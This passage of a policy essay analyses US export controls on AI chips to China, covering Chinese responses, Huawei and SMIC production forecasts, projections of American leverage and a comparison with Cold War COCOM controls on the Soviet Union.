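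Some evidence supports the deterrence model. In January 2026, the month Washington eased the H200 rule, China imposed export controls on Japan, an American ally, and its rare-earth shipments to Japan fell by 78 percent in two months. AsiaOne's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026) reports that by November, Chinese rare-earth exports were still far below their level before the trade war escalated, and China had met only a fraction of its promises to buy American farm goods other than soybeans. In the same article, Dan Wang of the consultancy Eurasia Group said that China had gained from eased technology controls and the American stance on Taiwan, while the United States had gained nothing strategically.

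Shen Weizhong, a former Chinese diplomat, told the same outlet that China had learned to keep its promises "step by step" instead of all at once. That could mean Beijing takes American concessions and gives little back. It could equally mean Beijing is protecting itself in case Washington reverses its chip policy again, as it has done repeatedly.

### The November 2026 rule

The rule on rented computing is the clearest test so far, because it covered only advanced chips and came during the tariff truce. The next day, China's Foreign Ministry accused the United States of "unjustifiably suppressing the development of China's high-tech industries", as Xinhua's *U.S. chip export restrictions "typical economic coercion"* (2026) reports. The Commerce Ministry said the rule went against what the two presidents had agreed and threatened countermeasures if Washington persisted, according to Global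 Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026).

Xi Jinping nevertheless broke with protocol to greet Trump at Shenzhen airport, and they met on 19 November. China's official account of the meeting did not mention chip controls, but it included Xi's warning to avoid "major setbacks" over Taiwan, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Beijing left the public complaints about chips to ministry spokespeople but raised Taiwan at the highest level, which suggests it cares more about Taiwan. Rhodium Group's *The real stakes of the AI race* warns that the two disputes could merge, because a cornered China might look for leverage in the Taiwan Strait. China's response in November gave no sign of this.

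Chinese analysts also sounded calmer than the ministries. Shen said the Chinese saw such "noises" as a natural part of the relationship. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) quotes the telecoms expert Xiang Ligang as saying that the gap between the best Chinese and American models could last "for quite some time", but that China could compete on affordable AI. The article appeared in Global Times, a state newspaper with a reason to project confidence. Developers have been more openly frustrated. In a debate reported by IT Brief New Zealand, a supporter of the controls quoted DeepSeek's chief executive as saying that money had never been the problem, but chip bans were. The chief executive was complaining about a shortage, not expressing fear of an attack.

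China may only have been waiting to retaliate. The trade truce runs to 10 January, and the two leaders expected to meet again in Miami in mid-December. If China retaliates over chips once the truce ends, there will be stronger evidence of a spiral.

For now, hard bargaining explains the record better than either of Jervis's models. The controls have clearly made Beijing distrust American suppliers. There is much less evidence that they have made Beijing see an American success in AI as a disaster, which is what enmity means in the race models.

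### Was China racing for superintelligence?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge University's Centre for the Future of Intelligence, argues in *China isn't racing to artificial general intelligence* that American companies are racing to build superintelligence but China is not. Many American supporters of the controls assume that China is trying to build it first.

China's policy documents largely support him. Obsolete's *China Hawks are Manufacturing an AI Arms Race* points out that the 2017 national AI plan, which alarmed Washington, aimed for an industry worth 1 trillion yuan by 2030, an ordinary growth target. According to Transformer, the later AI+ Initiative aims to spread AI through the economy and doesn't mention AGI. The five-year plan published in March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. Beijing also hasn't tried to pool the country's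 computing power, which a state programme to build AGI would probably require.

Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the idea of an AI race between the United States and China a "dangerous fiction" because believing it could make it true. If American leaders believe they are in a race, they speed up development and deny China technology. Chinese leaders may then conclude that the United States is seeking permanent dominance through AI and start racing too. At a 2025 conference in Shanghai, a Chinese participant complained that the opening line of Trump's AI Action Plan, which declared a race for global dominance, made it very hard to argue for safety rules in China.

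Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, develop this argument in an October paper. They describe three dangers of racing:

- The United States might lose.
- The race might start a war. Nobody can count AI as they count missiles, so each side may misjudge its strength or fear that the other is about to gain a decisive advantage.
- Both countries might neglect safety and lose control of AI that is far more intelligent than people.

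They doubt that either country would attack the other's AI programme now, because both have nuclear weapons and policymakers tend to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction. That could change if one side saw the other's AI rapidly improving itself. They also suggest that the United States has not consistently raced, since it agreed to sell H200 chips to China.

Rendall and colleagues recommend sharing research on how to make AI do what people intend, just as the United States told the Soviet Union about locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. In Jervis's terms, this research resembles a fortress more than a chip ban does, because it protects both sides without obviously threatening either. In the Stafford model, however, safer technology can tempt moderately hostile states to take bigger risks.

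One reply is that Chinese developers are competing hard, whatever their government intends. The heads of DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, though their companies have far less money than American ones. An article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" and likely to follow closely if American companies reach superintelligence. So Chinese models a few months behind could put pressure on American companies even if Beijing has no plan to win a race.

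Another reply is that public documents would not reveal a secret programme and governments change their minds. Rendall and colleagues say only that China does not seem to be racing "in public". *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites a 1 trillion yuan investment that Bank of China announced, and a Reuters report that China told its AI leaders to avoid travelling to the United States. Both suggest that Beijing considers AI strategically important, but they don't show that it is racing to build superintelligence.

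Ó hÉigeartaigh's prophecy also had not visibly come true by late 2026. After more than three years of chip controls, the March 2026 plan still treated general AI cautiously. The White House said in September that Xi had agreed to use Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence", but Xinhua's account of the November meeting still said "artificial intelligence". If China was not racing, the controls were less necessary than many supporters thought and had done less to provoke a race than critics feared.

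### Did the controls stop contacts on AI safety?

The controls did not stop official contacts. The Trump–Xi meetings in May and September 2026 produced agreements to improve communication about AI risks, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026). In September the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI incidents and to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

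Washington was still licensing H200 sales at the time, so those talks might have depended on looser controls. The November meeting is a harder test because it came three days after the new rule. Bessent said Trump and Xi agreed there that a human must always be involved in major military decisions that use AI. Xinhua reported, less specifically, that Xi called for closer coordination on AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Neither account describes a way for either side to check that the other complies.

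Experts also kept meeting, though this sometimes drew political criticism. When Senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on Capitol Hill with two Chinese scientists in spring 2026, conservatives accused him of "schmoozing" with Chinese officials. Some Chinese experts have also been told to avoid the United States. Export controls do not forbid such meetings, and the wider talk of a race seems to have done more to discourage them. Without the controls, the two countries might have started sharing test results or safety methods by now, but nothing in their public dealings shows that they were close to doing so before October 2022.

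## Estimating when Chinese chips replace American ones and what leverage is lost

Beijing's distrust of American suppliers will hurt the United States more once Chinese companies no longer need those suppliers. In late 2026, these companies run many of their models on Chinese chips but still train the best ones mostly on Nvidia's. Chinese factories are unlikely to match Nvidia's output or quality by 2030. American leverage could shrink sooner, because it depends on the share of China's compute that comes from abroad, and China can rely on its own chips even if they are worse.

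### Designing and making the chips

Epoch AI calculates that Huawei's Ascend 950DT, an AI chip due at the end of 2026, does about half as many 8-bit calculations a second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. In 4-bit calculations, Nvidia's B300 is nearly seven times as fast as the 950DT.

Huawei plans to double the performance of its Ascend chips with each generation and has brought its schedule forward. Peddie (2026), in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*, reports that the training version of the next chip, the 960, will arrive three quarters early. AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026) puts the launch of the earlier of the two 960 models in the first quarter of 2027. Even so, Epoch AI expects no Ascend chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, released in late 2024, until the 970 arrives in late 2028.

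By ChinaTalk's count, Cambricon, a smaller designer, had sold about 170,000 AI chips by early 2026. JP Morgan analysts expected Cambricon to get 300,000 to 350,000 large chips from its manufacturer in 2026 and up to 480,000 in 2027, according to 3DTested's *China's chip champions ramp up production of AI accelerators at domestic fabs*.

That manufacturer is SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, which also supplies Huawei. SMIC has no extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, so it prints fine patterns in several passes on older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Its best process fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, half as many as the TSMC process behind Nvidia's newest chips. SMIC takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend, while TSMC takes about three for similar chips, according to JP Morgan estimates in Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion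 in AI chip revenue this year*.

Many of SMIC's dies (the individual pieces of silicon) don't work, and large ones fail more often. If defects fall evenly across a wafer:

- share of dies that work = e^(−defects per square millimetre × die area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre phone chip with a 70 percent yield. At the same defect rate, 18 percent of dies would work at 665 square millimetres, roughly the die size of Huawei's older Ascend 910C, and 35 percent at 400 square millimetres, roughly that of the Ascend 950. Huawei probably chose smaller dies for the 950 because it now depends more on SMIC and less on dies from TSMC.

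### Memory is the tightest bottleneck

Huawei could make more AI chips if it had more high-bandwidth memory. In late 2024, before American controls on this memory took effect, Chinese firms stockpiled about 13 million foreign-made stacks of it. Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out in 2026. It estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascends that year, using memory from several sources:

| Memory | Ascend chips in 2026 |
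|---|---|
| Slower types that Chinese firms can make | 750,000 |
| Foreign high-bandwidth memory, mainly stockpiled | 430,000 |
| Chinese high-bandwidth memory | 240,000 |
| Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory | 80,000 |

Only 16 percent of these chips would use Chinese high-bandwidth memory, which comes almost entirely from CXMT, China's largest memory maker. SemiAnalysis expects CXMT to go from 30,000 wafers of this memory a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028.

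The Straits Times' *Huawei set to unveil China's best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign* (2026) reports that Huawei recently raised the 950DT's price by 60 percent, telling customers that components were scarce. DeepSeek plans to install at least 160,000 of these chips in a data centre in Inner Mongolia. That is half of the 950DTs that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026.

### Lithography is the slowest step to replace

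China's chip factories still depend on ASML's machines. CSIS's *Breakthroughs or Boasts?* attributes their 7-nanometre chips to DUV machines that China stockpiled before restrictions took effect, and adds that rumours of Chinese machines capable of making 5-nanometre chips have proved false.

A Shanghai company delivered its first five advanced DUV machines in July 2026 for factory testing on much coarser 28-nanometre chips, according to DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026). *Chinese chipmaking tool roadmaps examined* (James, 2026) puts China's output at five machines a year, compared with ASML's 130.

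EUV development is at an earlier stage. A state-run project has built a prototype, reportedly with parts from used ASML machines, that produces EUV light but has not made working chips. Li (2026) reports in *China's 90%-localized EUV light source debuts at 15W* that a start-up showed a 15-watt light source in October 2026 that is still three to five years from mass production.

*A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026) bases its estimates on how long the same steps took elsewhere. For DUV, 30 years passed between the first research machine in 1988 and TSMC's commercial 7-nanometre production in 2018. Adding 30 years to the founding of China's oldest lithography company in 2002 gives 2032, and other starting points give dates up to 2038. For EUV, adding 12 to 14 years to the Chinese prototype of 2025 gives 2037 to 2039.

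One company's history is weak evidence for a forecast. China could move faster than ASML did because it already knows which approaches worked and has hired former ASML engineers. AI could also speed up the software and simulation work, though Low and colleagues consider this effect very uncertain. However, ASML could rely on world-leading suppliers of lenses and lasers, and China has none as experienced. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis predicted in March 2026 that China would have fully domestic DUV machines and "pre-commercial" EUV ones by 2030. His prediction is compatible with the later dates for EUV, since ASML's own EUV machines were pre-commercial from 2006 to 2019.

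### Software keeps developers on Nvidia

Nvidia's software, CUDA, gets more out of each chip than Huawei's equivalent, CANN. When DeepSeek tried to train a model on Huawei's Ascend chips, it could not complete a training run even with help from Huawei's engineers, and it went back to Nvidia's. Running a finished model is easier than training one. Tao notes that widely used open-source software now lists support for DeepSeek's V4 Pro on several Ascend systems.

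Huawei also connects far more chips into one system than Nvidia does, up to 8,192 in the version due at the end of 2026. This can make up for weak chips if the software keeps most of the traffic between neighbouring chips. Huawei has not published the measurements that would show how well this works.

### Output up to 2030

| Forecaster | Method | Huawei's compute output as a share of Nvidia's |
|---|---|---|
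| Council on Foreign Relations | Deliberately generous chip numbers | 5% in 2025, 4% in 2026, 2% in 2027 |
| Epoch AI, all memory | Adds up the memory Huawei can get from each source | Under 4% in 2026 |
| Epoch AI, Chinese high-bandwidth memory only | Converts memory makers' planned wafers into chips | 0.5% in 2026, 1% in 2028 |
| Epoch AI, optimistic case | Assumes 18 times as many memory wafers by the end of 2030 as in 2026 | 2030 output equal to 12 to 18% of Nvidia's in 2028 |

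Smuggling would not close the gap. Even if Huawei smuggled ten times as much memory in 2028 as Chinese factories could supply, which Epoch AI considers implausible, it would reach about 11 percent of Nvidia's output.

Past forecasts of Huawei's chip output were mostly too low. For 2025, Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* cited a reported target of 400,000 chips. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* used 800,000 as a "very aggressive" assumption, double the highest public estimate. Epoch AI now thinks Huawei did make about 800,000. SemiAnalysis came closest by forecasting 805,000, according to The Decoder's *Huawei's AI chip production boom reportedly faces a critical shortage*.

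The same thing may have happened with 2026. A Bloomberg report, summarised in IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, described Huawei's plan to make up to 1.6 million dies, enough for about 800,000 chips with two dies each. Epoch AI now estimates almost twice as many chips, though half of them use slower memory.

Forecasts of Huawei's output as a percentage of Nvidia's have been more accurate, because Nvidia's output grew too. However, nobody outside Huawei knows exactly how many chips it makes, and an accurate forecast for one year ahead gives little reason to trust one for 2030.

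### Did the controls cause China's push for its own chips?

China wanted its own chip industry long before 2022. It founded its first lithography company under a state research programme in 2002 and began another lithography push in 2008. In 2014 it created a national chip fund of about 139 billion yuan. A year later it launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan that aimed for domestic firms to supply 70 percent of core components and materials by 2025. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S.-China Chip War, With Chris McGuire*, McGuire, a former White House official, says that successive five-year plans increasingly stressed technological independence.

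State funding grew faster after 2022. The second chip fund, in 2019, had about 204 billion yuan, 47 percent more than the first. The third, in 2024, had 344 billion yuan (about $47.5 billion), 69 percent more than the second. But American pressure began before 2022. Steinfeld's *Chips, China and Choke Points* records that the United States blacklisted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC in 2020, so the second fund may also have been partly a response to that pressure.

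Demand for Chinese products changed more clearly than funding. Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market fell from about 90 percent before the controls to less than 60 percent afterward, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*. Before the controls, Chinese chipmakers avoided domestic machines whenever they could buy better foreign ones. Afterward, they bought many more Chinese machines for etching, cleaning and depositing material on wafers, and SMIC began testing a Chinese lithography machine.

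Beijing itself created some of the demand for Chinese chips. It pressed data centres to use them, and let only certain institutions order H200s, and only for certain uses. It also approved Huawei and Cambricon chips for public-sector purchase, according to *China AI Chips*, a market overview by the consultancy ChoZan. Some of this pressure came while Washington was allowing sales, so a US ban did not directly cause it, though fear of another ban probably contributed.

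Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* notes that Chinese chip development sped up as the controls tightened. The worldwide AI boom began at about the same time and would have raised demand for Chinese chips even without the controls. Google and Amazon also design their own AI chips without export controls forcing them to.

Other industries show that China can pursue independence even when it can still buy foreign products. McGuire names electric cars and drones as fields where Chinese firms caught up or took the lead, and chips as the main exception. China therefore probably would have sought independence in chips without the controls, but the controls gave Chinese suppliers customers who had previously preferred foreign products.

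### Controls on chips and controls on machines

A ban on finished chips creates demand for Chinese substitutes, while a ban on chipmaking machines or memory makes those substitutes harder to produce. How the two bans together affect Chinese output depends on whether Chinese suppliers are short of customers or equipment.

Chinese chipmakers are short of equipment and memory in 2026. Huawei can't meet the demand it already has, so more H200 sales to China would have reduced its production little. This weakens Nvidia's argument that every chip it cannot sell helps Huawei, at least for now. The argument will get stronger if Chinese memory production grows as planned, because Huawei will then need customers for many more chips.

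Denying China American chips already helps Huawei in two other ways. Scarcity keeps its prices up, and Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* reports that Huawei expected its AI chip revenue to rise from $7.5 billion to $12 billion in a year. Developers who have to use Huawei's Ascend chips also find faults in its CANN software, which Huawei can then fix.

Epoch AI concludes that the controls have made progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei, mainly by restricting memory and lithography. Steinfeld warns that the controls may also push Chinese firms towards technologies that the United States can't control. Huawei's plan to stack layers of processor circuits is a possible example, since it relies partly on bonding machines that China can still import. But Huawei does not expect to use the method in Ascend chips until 2030, and export controls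 cover some of the other machines the method needs.

China can also still buy some older DUV machines from ASML. The MATCH Act, a bill in Congress, is meant to stop those sales. It would slow the supply of Chinese chips and, unlike a further ban on Nvidia chips, would not create new demand for them.

### How leverage falls year by year

A simple measure of leverage is the foreign share of China's AI compute, counting chips that Chinese companies buy, smuggle or rent from abroad. By ChinaTalk's figures, that share was 68 percent in early 2026, or about 1.9 million of 2.8 million H100-equivalents.

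The table below projects this share under two policies. It assumes that Chinese factories add 0.9 million H100-equivalents in 2026, 1 million in 2027, 1.5 million in 2028, 3 million in 2029 and 6 million in 2030. The 2026 figure is close to Epoch AI's estimate for Huawei, the 2030 figure is half the low end of Epoch's optimistic case, and the three in between are invented.

In the denial scenario, 0.3 million foreign H100-equivalents still reach China each year. In the continued-sales scenario, China gets 2 million a year, roughly matching its companies' reported H200 orders. Chinese chip output is also a fifth lower from 2028 than under denial, because some customers choose Nvidia. In both scenarios, no chips wear out.

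| Date | Foreign share under denial | China's total under denial | Foreign share under continued sales | China's total under continued sales |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2026 | 68% | 2.8 million | 68% | 2.8 million |
| End of 2026 | 55% | 4.0 million | 68% | 5.7 million |
| End of 2027 | 47% | 5.3 million | 68% | 8.7 million |
| End of 2028 | 39% | 7.1 million | 66% | 11.9 million |
| End of 2029 | 30% | 10.4 million | 61% | 16.3 million |
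| End of 2030 | 20% | 16.7 million | 52% | 23.1 million |

Continued sales preserve far more leverage, but in 2028 they also leave China with about two-thirds more compute than denial would.

The foreign share overstates what Washington could take away. Washington can't recall chips already in China, so a threat to stop sales affects only new supply. Under continued sales, foreign chips make up 67 percent of new supply in 2027 but only 29 percent in 2030. Under denial, their share falls from 23 to 5 percent over the same period, and most of those are chips that American officials are already failing to stop. Continued sales therefore only delay the loss of leverage.

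The result depends heavily on Chinese output. If Chinese factories kept making 1.5 million chips a year after 2028, the foreign share under denial would be 32 percent at the end of 2030. If they made 15 million in 2030, it would be 13 percent. Controls on machines and memory thus help preserve leverage even when the United States sells China no chips.

The measure also excludes leverage further up the supply chain. It counts an Ascend chip as Chinese even if SMIC made it on an ASML machine with Japanese photoresist, the light-sensitive coating used in lithography. Chinese firms supply less than 1 percent of the photoresist for several older kinds of DUV machine. The Netherlands and Japan hold much of this remaining leverage, so Washington would need their help to use it.

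### What an independent supply chain means for safety

Governments that want to slow dangerous AI development may one day need to know how many chips each country has, set conditions on their use, or stop new deliveries. Washington has some ability to do all three when the supplier is American, because it can check Nvidia's sales records, require location checks as a condition of sale, and refuse export licences. If Huawei designs the chips, SMIC makes them and CXMT supplies the memory, Washington can do none of this alone.

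ChinaTalk's estimates show that chips from some sources are harder to count than others. The top of its range is 1.4 times the bottom for legal foreign purchases, and about 2 times for Chinese-made chips, 3 for rented ones and 7 for smuggled ones. Denying China legal imports encourages buyers to replace them with Chinese-made chips, which are somewhat harder to count, and smuggled chips, which are much harder.

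China could still agree to limits once it no longer needs American chips. The United States and the Soviet Union counted each other's missiles under arms control treaties, though neither had supplied missiles to the other. But such an agreement needs Beijing's consent to inspections, and the United States would have less to offer or withhold to get that consent.

### Is unused leverage worth keeping?

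Supporters of denying China chips can reply that leverage matters little if nobody uses it to make AI safer. So far Washington has used it to bargain for a share of Nvidia's revenue and for rare earths, not for safety testing. Denial at least gives the United States a larger lead while the leverage lasts.

This reply is strong if the most dangerous period comes before 2030. By the end of the decade, Washington could withhold less than a third of China's new compute even if sales continued. Leverage is worth keeping mainly if the two governments might negotiate limits on AI in the next two or three years, perhaps after a serious accident.

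The essay *Chip Production Policy Won't Matter as Much as You'd Think* goes further, arguing that chip production policy comes too late if powerful AI is near and matters little if powerful AI is far away. After readers objected, its author added that export controls probably would matter. Controls on sales can take effect within weeks, whereas a new factory takes years to build.

Another reply is that Beijing would have sought independence anyway. That answers the claim that denial provoked China into making more chips, but much leverage would be lost even without provocation. If Chinese output in the example were the same under both policies, the foreign share at the end of 2030 would still be 20 percent under denial and 47 percent under continued sales. Most of the difference comes from the American chips that China does not receive under denial.

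However, Beijing's wish for independence weakens the alternative of continued sales. Sales preserve leverage only if Beijing lets Chinese companies buy the chips, which it was reluctant to do in 2026.

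## Comparing with Western controls on the Soviet Union

The chip controls on China are only four years old, so they can't show how a rival adapts over decades. Western controls on the Soviet Union lasted from 1949 to 1994. They probably slowed Soviet progress in electronics, but the Soviet economic system did more to hold it back. The controls also pushed the Soviet Union towards theft and copying. There is little sign that they made the arms race as a whole more or less intense.

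### How COCOM worked

The United States and its allies ran the controls through COCOM, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls. It eventually had 17 members: Japan, Australia and every NATO country except Iceland. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), COCOM never became a treaty because some governments wanted to play down their discrimination against the Soviet bloc.

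The committee met in Paris and kept three lists, covering nuclear equipment, weapons, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. Decisions had to be unanimous, so one government could block a sale by any other. But COCOM had only 14 staff in the 1980s and could not punish anyone. Each member enforced the rules through its own laws.

A member could ask for an exception to sell a listed item by arguing that the item no longer mattered militarily or that the buyer was unlikely to use it for weapons. In the 1970s, when relations with Moscow eased, members made thousands of these requests a year. Under one exception, the Nixon administration let an American company, Bryant Grinder, sell the Soviet Union machines for making precision ball bearings. The sale probably improved the guidance of Soviet missiles.

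COCOM's members wanted to preserve lead time, the number of years by which Western military technology was ahead, according to a review in Phenomenal World of Mario Daniels and John Krige's history of export controls. They did not expect to keep any technology from Moscow forever.

In 1976 a Pentagon panel under Fred Bucy, an executive at the chipmaker Texas Instruments, recommended stricter controls on design and manufacturing know-how than on finished products. American officials now use similar reasoning when they restrict chipmaking machines. But the panel's argument set no obvious limit on what to control. The panel held that even computers in ordinary commercial use deserved control, because they improved the Soviets' "cultural preparedness" to exploit advanced technology.

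### How far behind the Soviet Union was

The Soviet Union started close behind the leaders in computing. Its first stored-program digital computer ran in 1951, two years after Britain's (Goodman 1979, *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*). It then fell behind, partly by choice. Soviet planners saw computers mainly as tools for scientific calculation, and the armed forces did not push for mass production. Soviet factories made perhaps 3,000 of one important family of machines in about 15 years, while IBM built more than 14,000 of its 1400 series between 1960 and 1963. Goodman concludes that the Soviet military knew what the Americans were doing and could have had better computers sooner if it had wanted them.

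The table combines Goodman's dates with later estimates. The figures for the late 1970s come from *Time*, those for 1984 from the CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985), and those for microelectronics from the Pentagon, as reported by Lind and Mastanduno.

| Period | Technology | Soviet lag |
|---|---|---|
| 1951 | First stored-program digital computer | 2 years |
| 1964 | Large computers built with transistors | About 6 years |
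| Mid-1970s | Microelectronics | 10 to 12 years |
| Late 1970s | Computers in general | 3 to 10 years |
| 1984 | Microprocessors | 4 to 6 years |
| 1984 | High-performance magnetic storage | More than 10 years |
| Mid-1980s | Microelectronics | 4 to 6 years |

These lags compare the dates when each side first had a given product, so they understate how far behind the Soviet Union was. The CIA thought that counting volume and quality would add at least several years to the American lead in computers. Companies outside the communist countries shipped more than 60 million microprocessors in 1983, and the agency suspected that Soviet output was between a hundredth and a thousandth of that. The Soviet Union could copy a chip within a few years but couldn't make it in large numbers.

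It is hard to say how much of the lag the controls caused. Maurice Mountain, who directed the Pentagon's export control work, estimated in 1978 that controls had contributed to an American lead of two to five years in electronics, though he was judging his own programme. The economist Philip Hanson, whose study Lind and Mastanduno call authoritative, said only that the embargo was "probably" an important constraint on Soviet military capabilities.

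The CIA listed many reasons for the Soviet lag in computers, all of them internal. Managers worked to meet production quotas and gained little from taking risks. Secrecy kept engineers from learning about one another's work, and officials feared that widespread computers would weaken their control of information.

The agency also described a complete factory that the Soviet Union bought. In December 1976, Japanese engineers handed over a plant in Yerevan that could make 120 million bits of computer memory a year. In its first 18 months it made fewer than eight million, less than 5 percent of capacity, reportedly because Soviet metals were of poor quality. The Japanese supplier stopped making that type of memory in the year it delivered the plant.

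### The decision to copy IBM

In December 1967 the Soviet leadership ordered a single family of computers to be developed for the whole economy and allowed its designers to rely on foreign technology. The designers based it on IBM's System/360, a family of compatible machines announced in 1964. Mikhail Sulim, a deputy minister, argued against the choice, warning that System/360 was already obsolete, and resigned in 1970. The military also objected, seeing foreign designs as a security risk and a humiliation.

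In a master's thesis on the decision, Cappiello argues that looser Western controls encouraged it. IBM had already sold computers to Bulgaria, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, so Soviet planners expected access to keep improving and saw less reason to pay for their own designs. If that is right, selling computers may have weakened Soviet innovation more than refusing to sell them. Commerce Secretary Lutnick hoped H20 sales would have much the same effect on China.

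However, the dates fit this explanation poorly. Holland (1974), in *Soviet Cybernetics Review, Vol. 4, No. 3*, reported that a senior Soviet official had leaked the plan about ten years earlier to copy System/360. That was soon after IBM announced the machines and before most of the loosening that Cappiello describes. Easier trade may have helped supporters of copying win the argument, but it probably did not give them the idea.

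Copying gave the Soviet bloc a compatible range of computers and a large stock of Western programs to run on them. It also kept the bloc a generation behind, because by the time Soviet engineers had reproduced a Western design and equipped a factory to make it, Western companies had newer designs. Meanwhile, military computing became more secretive and lost contact with civilian work.

### Stealing and smuggling technology

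The KGB set up Directorate T in 1963 to obtain Western technology. By the early 1980s about 1,000 KGB agents were collecting it, including some 60 at the consulate near Silicon Valley and 100 at the embassy in Tokyo. A deputy director of the CIA said in 1982 that intelligence operations had supplied about 75 percent of the militarily significant Western technology in Soviet hands. ChinaTalk's *The Cold War History of Export Controls* says that COCOM unintentionally taught the Soviets to excel at smuggling and reverse engineering.

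Western governments learned the scale of this effort from Vladimir Vetrov, an officer of Directorate T who spied for France under the code name Farewell. The Pentagon used his papers to calculate that Soviet acquisitions had cut the American lead in microelectronics from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years a decade later. The Pentagon had a reason to emphasise the damage, because it wanted tighter controls. Even so, a change this large suggests that theft can undo much of what an embargo achieves.

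In the best-known case of smuggling, the Soviet Union needed only a few machines to make quieter submarine propellers. Between 1982 and 1984, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold it eight computer-controlled milling machines, which a Leningrad shipyard used for the work. Toshiba Machine had at first refused to sell, but changed its mind after learning that French firms were selling similar equipment.

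Lind and Mastanduno probably overstate the effect when they write at one point that NATO's sensors could no longer track these submarines. The propellers made tracking harder, but Soviet submarines had already begun to get quieter in the late 1970s, before the machines arrived, partly because an American spy ring led by John Walker had shown Moscow how easily the US Navy could follow them.

Smuggling on that scale would do little for Chinese AI developers, who need hundreds of thousands of chips. It could matter more for lithography machines, or for the parameters of a powerful model, which can all be taken in a single theft.

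### What the controls cost the United States

In 1987 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences found that the United States had lost $9.3 billion and 188,000 jobs in 1985 because of the controls. The figures come from *Estimate of Direct Economic Costs Associated with U.S. National Security Controls*, a report to the panel by a consultant, Finan.

Lost exports to other Western countries made up $5.9 billion of the total, more than four times the $1.4 billion in lost exports to communist countries. About 97 percent of the sales that needed a licence went to Western buyers, many of whom could avoid the paperwork by choosing a supplier from another country. The controls did the most commercial damage to sales of products of low or medium military importance, which buyers could most easily get elsewhere. Finan estimated the wider loss to the American economy at $17.1 billion, or about 0.4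 percent of its output.

The panel concluded that the controls had not significantly improved American security and were having an "increasingly corrosive effect" on relations with allies, according to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*. *NAS Panel Calls for Reform of US Export Controls* notes that the panel said it was not recommending a greater flow of technology to the East. Richard Perle, the Pentagon official in charge of export controls, denounced the report, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Battle once again joined over US limits on high-tech exports*.

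Supporters of the controls had a larger figure. The Heritage Foundation's *How Export Controls Defend the National Interest* cites a 1985 Pentagon estimate that Soviet acquisitions of Western technology cost Western defence budgets $20 billion to $50 billion a year. But the Soviet Union made those acquisitions while the controls were in force. The benefit of the controls would be the extra cost they prevented, which neither side measured.

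The same costs could recur with AI chips, because sellers now need licences to send them to Malaysia, Singapore and other countries that are not the target of the controls. If legitimate buyers there switch to other suppliers, American companies will lose sales that had nothing to do with China.

### Did denial change the arms race?

The controls did not stop the Soviet Union from competing with the United States as a military equal. One reason is that Moscow could choose who got scarce computers. The CIA believed in 1985 that the Soviet Union had enough computers for its most important military and civilian projects, and that the shortages affected everyone else, including its East European allies. The controls therefore hurt Soviet industry more than the military projects that worried the West most.

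Soviet military spending did not clearly respond to the controls either. The CIA estimated in 1983 that Soviet defence spending had grown by about 2 percent a year since 1976, roughly half the earlier rate, and that spending on new weapons had barely grown. The slowdown began while Western controls were fairly loose, and growth did not change sharply when the United States tightened the controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. These estimates are rough, because Moscow published a fictitious defence budget and the CIA had to work out what Soviet weapons would cost.

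Soviet military writing gives better evidence that falling behind in technology can redirect a competition. Marshal Nikolai Ogarkov, chief of the General Staff from 1977 until he lost the post in September 1984, argued that both sides already had more than enough nuclear weapons. In a May 1984 interview with the army's newspaper, he said that accurate long-range conventional weapons were becoming almost as effective as nuclear ones. These conventional weapons depend on electronics, so his argument implied that the Soviet Union should compete harder in the field where it was weakest.

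But Ogarkov was reacting to new American weapons, not to American trade policy. The embargo mattered to his argument mainly because it made those weapons harder to match. The CIA also expected competition with the West to force the Soviet Union to use more advanced technology in its weapons, which until then had generally been simpler than American ones.

Scholars disagree about whether technological weakness helped end the Cold War. The political scientists Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argue that economic decline and isolation from international production pushed Soviet leaders to retreat. Robert English gives more weight to new ideas among Soviet intellectuals and officials. If Brooks and Wohlforth are right, COCOM may have eventually helped reduce the rivalry, because it contributed to that isolation. But any such effect took about 40 years, and supporters of chip denial expect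 the critical period for AI to come within a few years.

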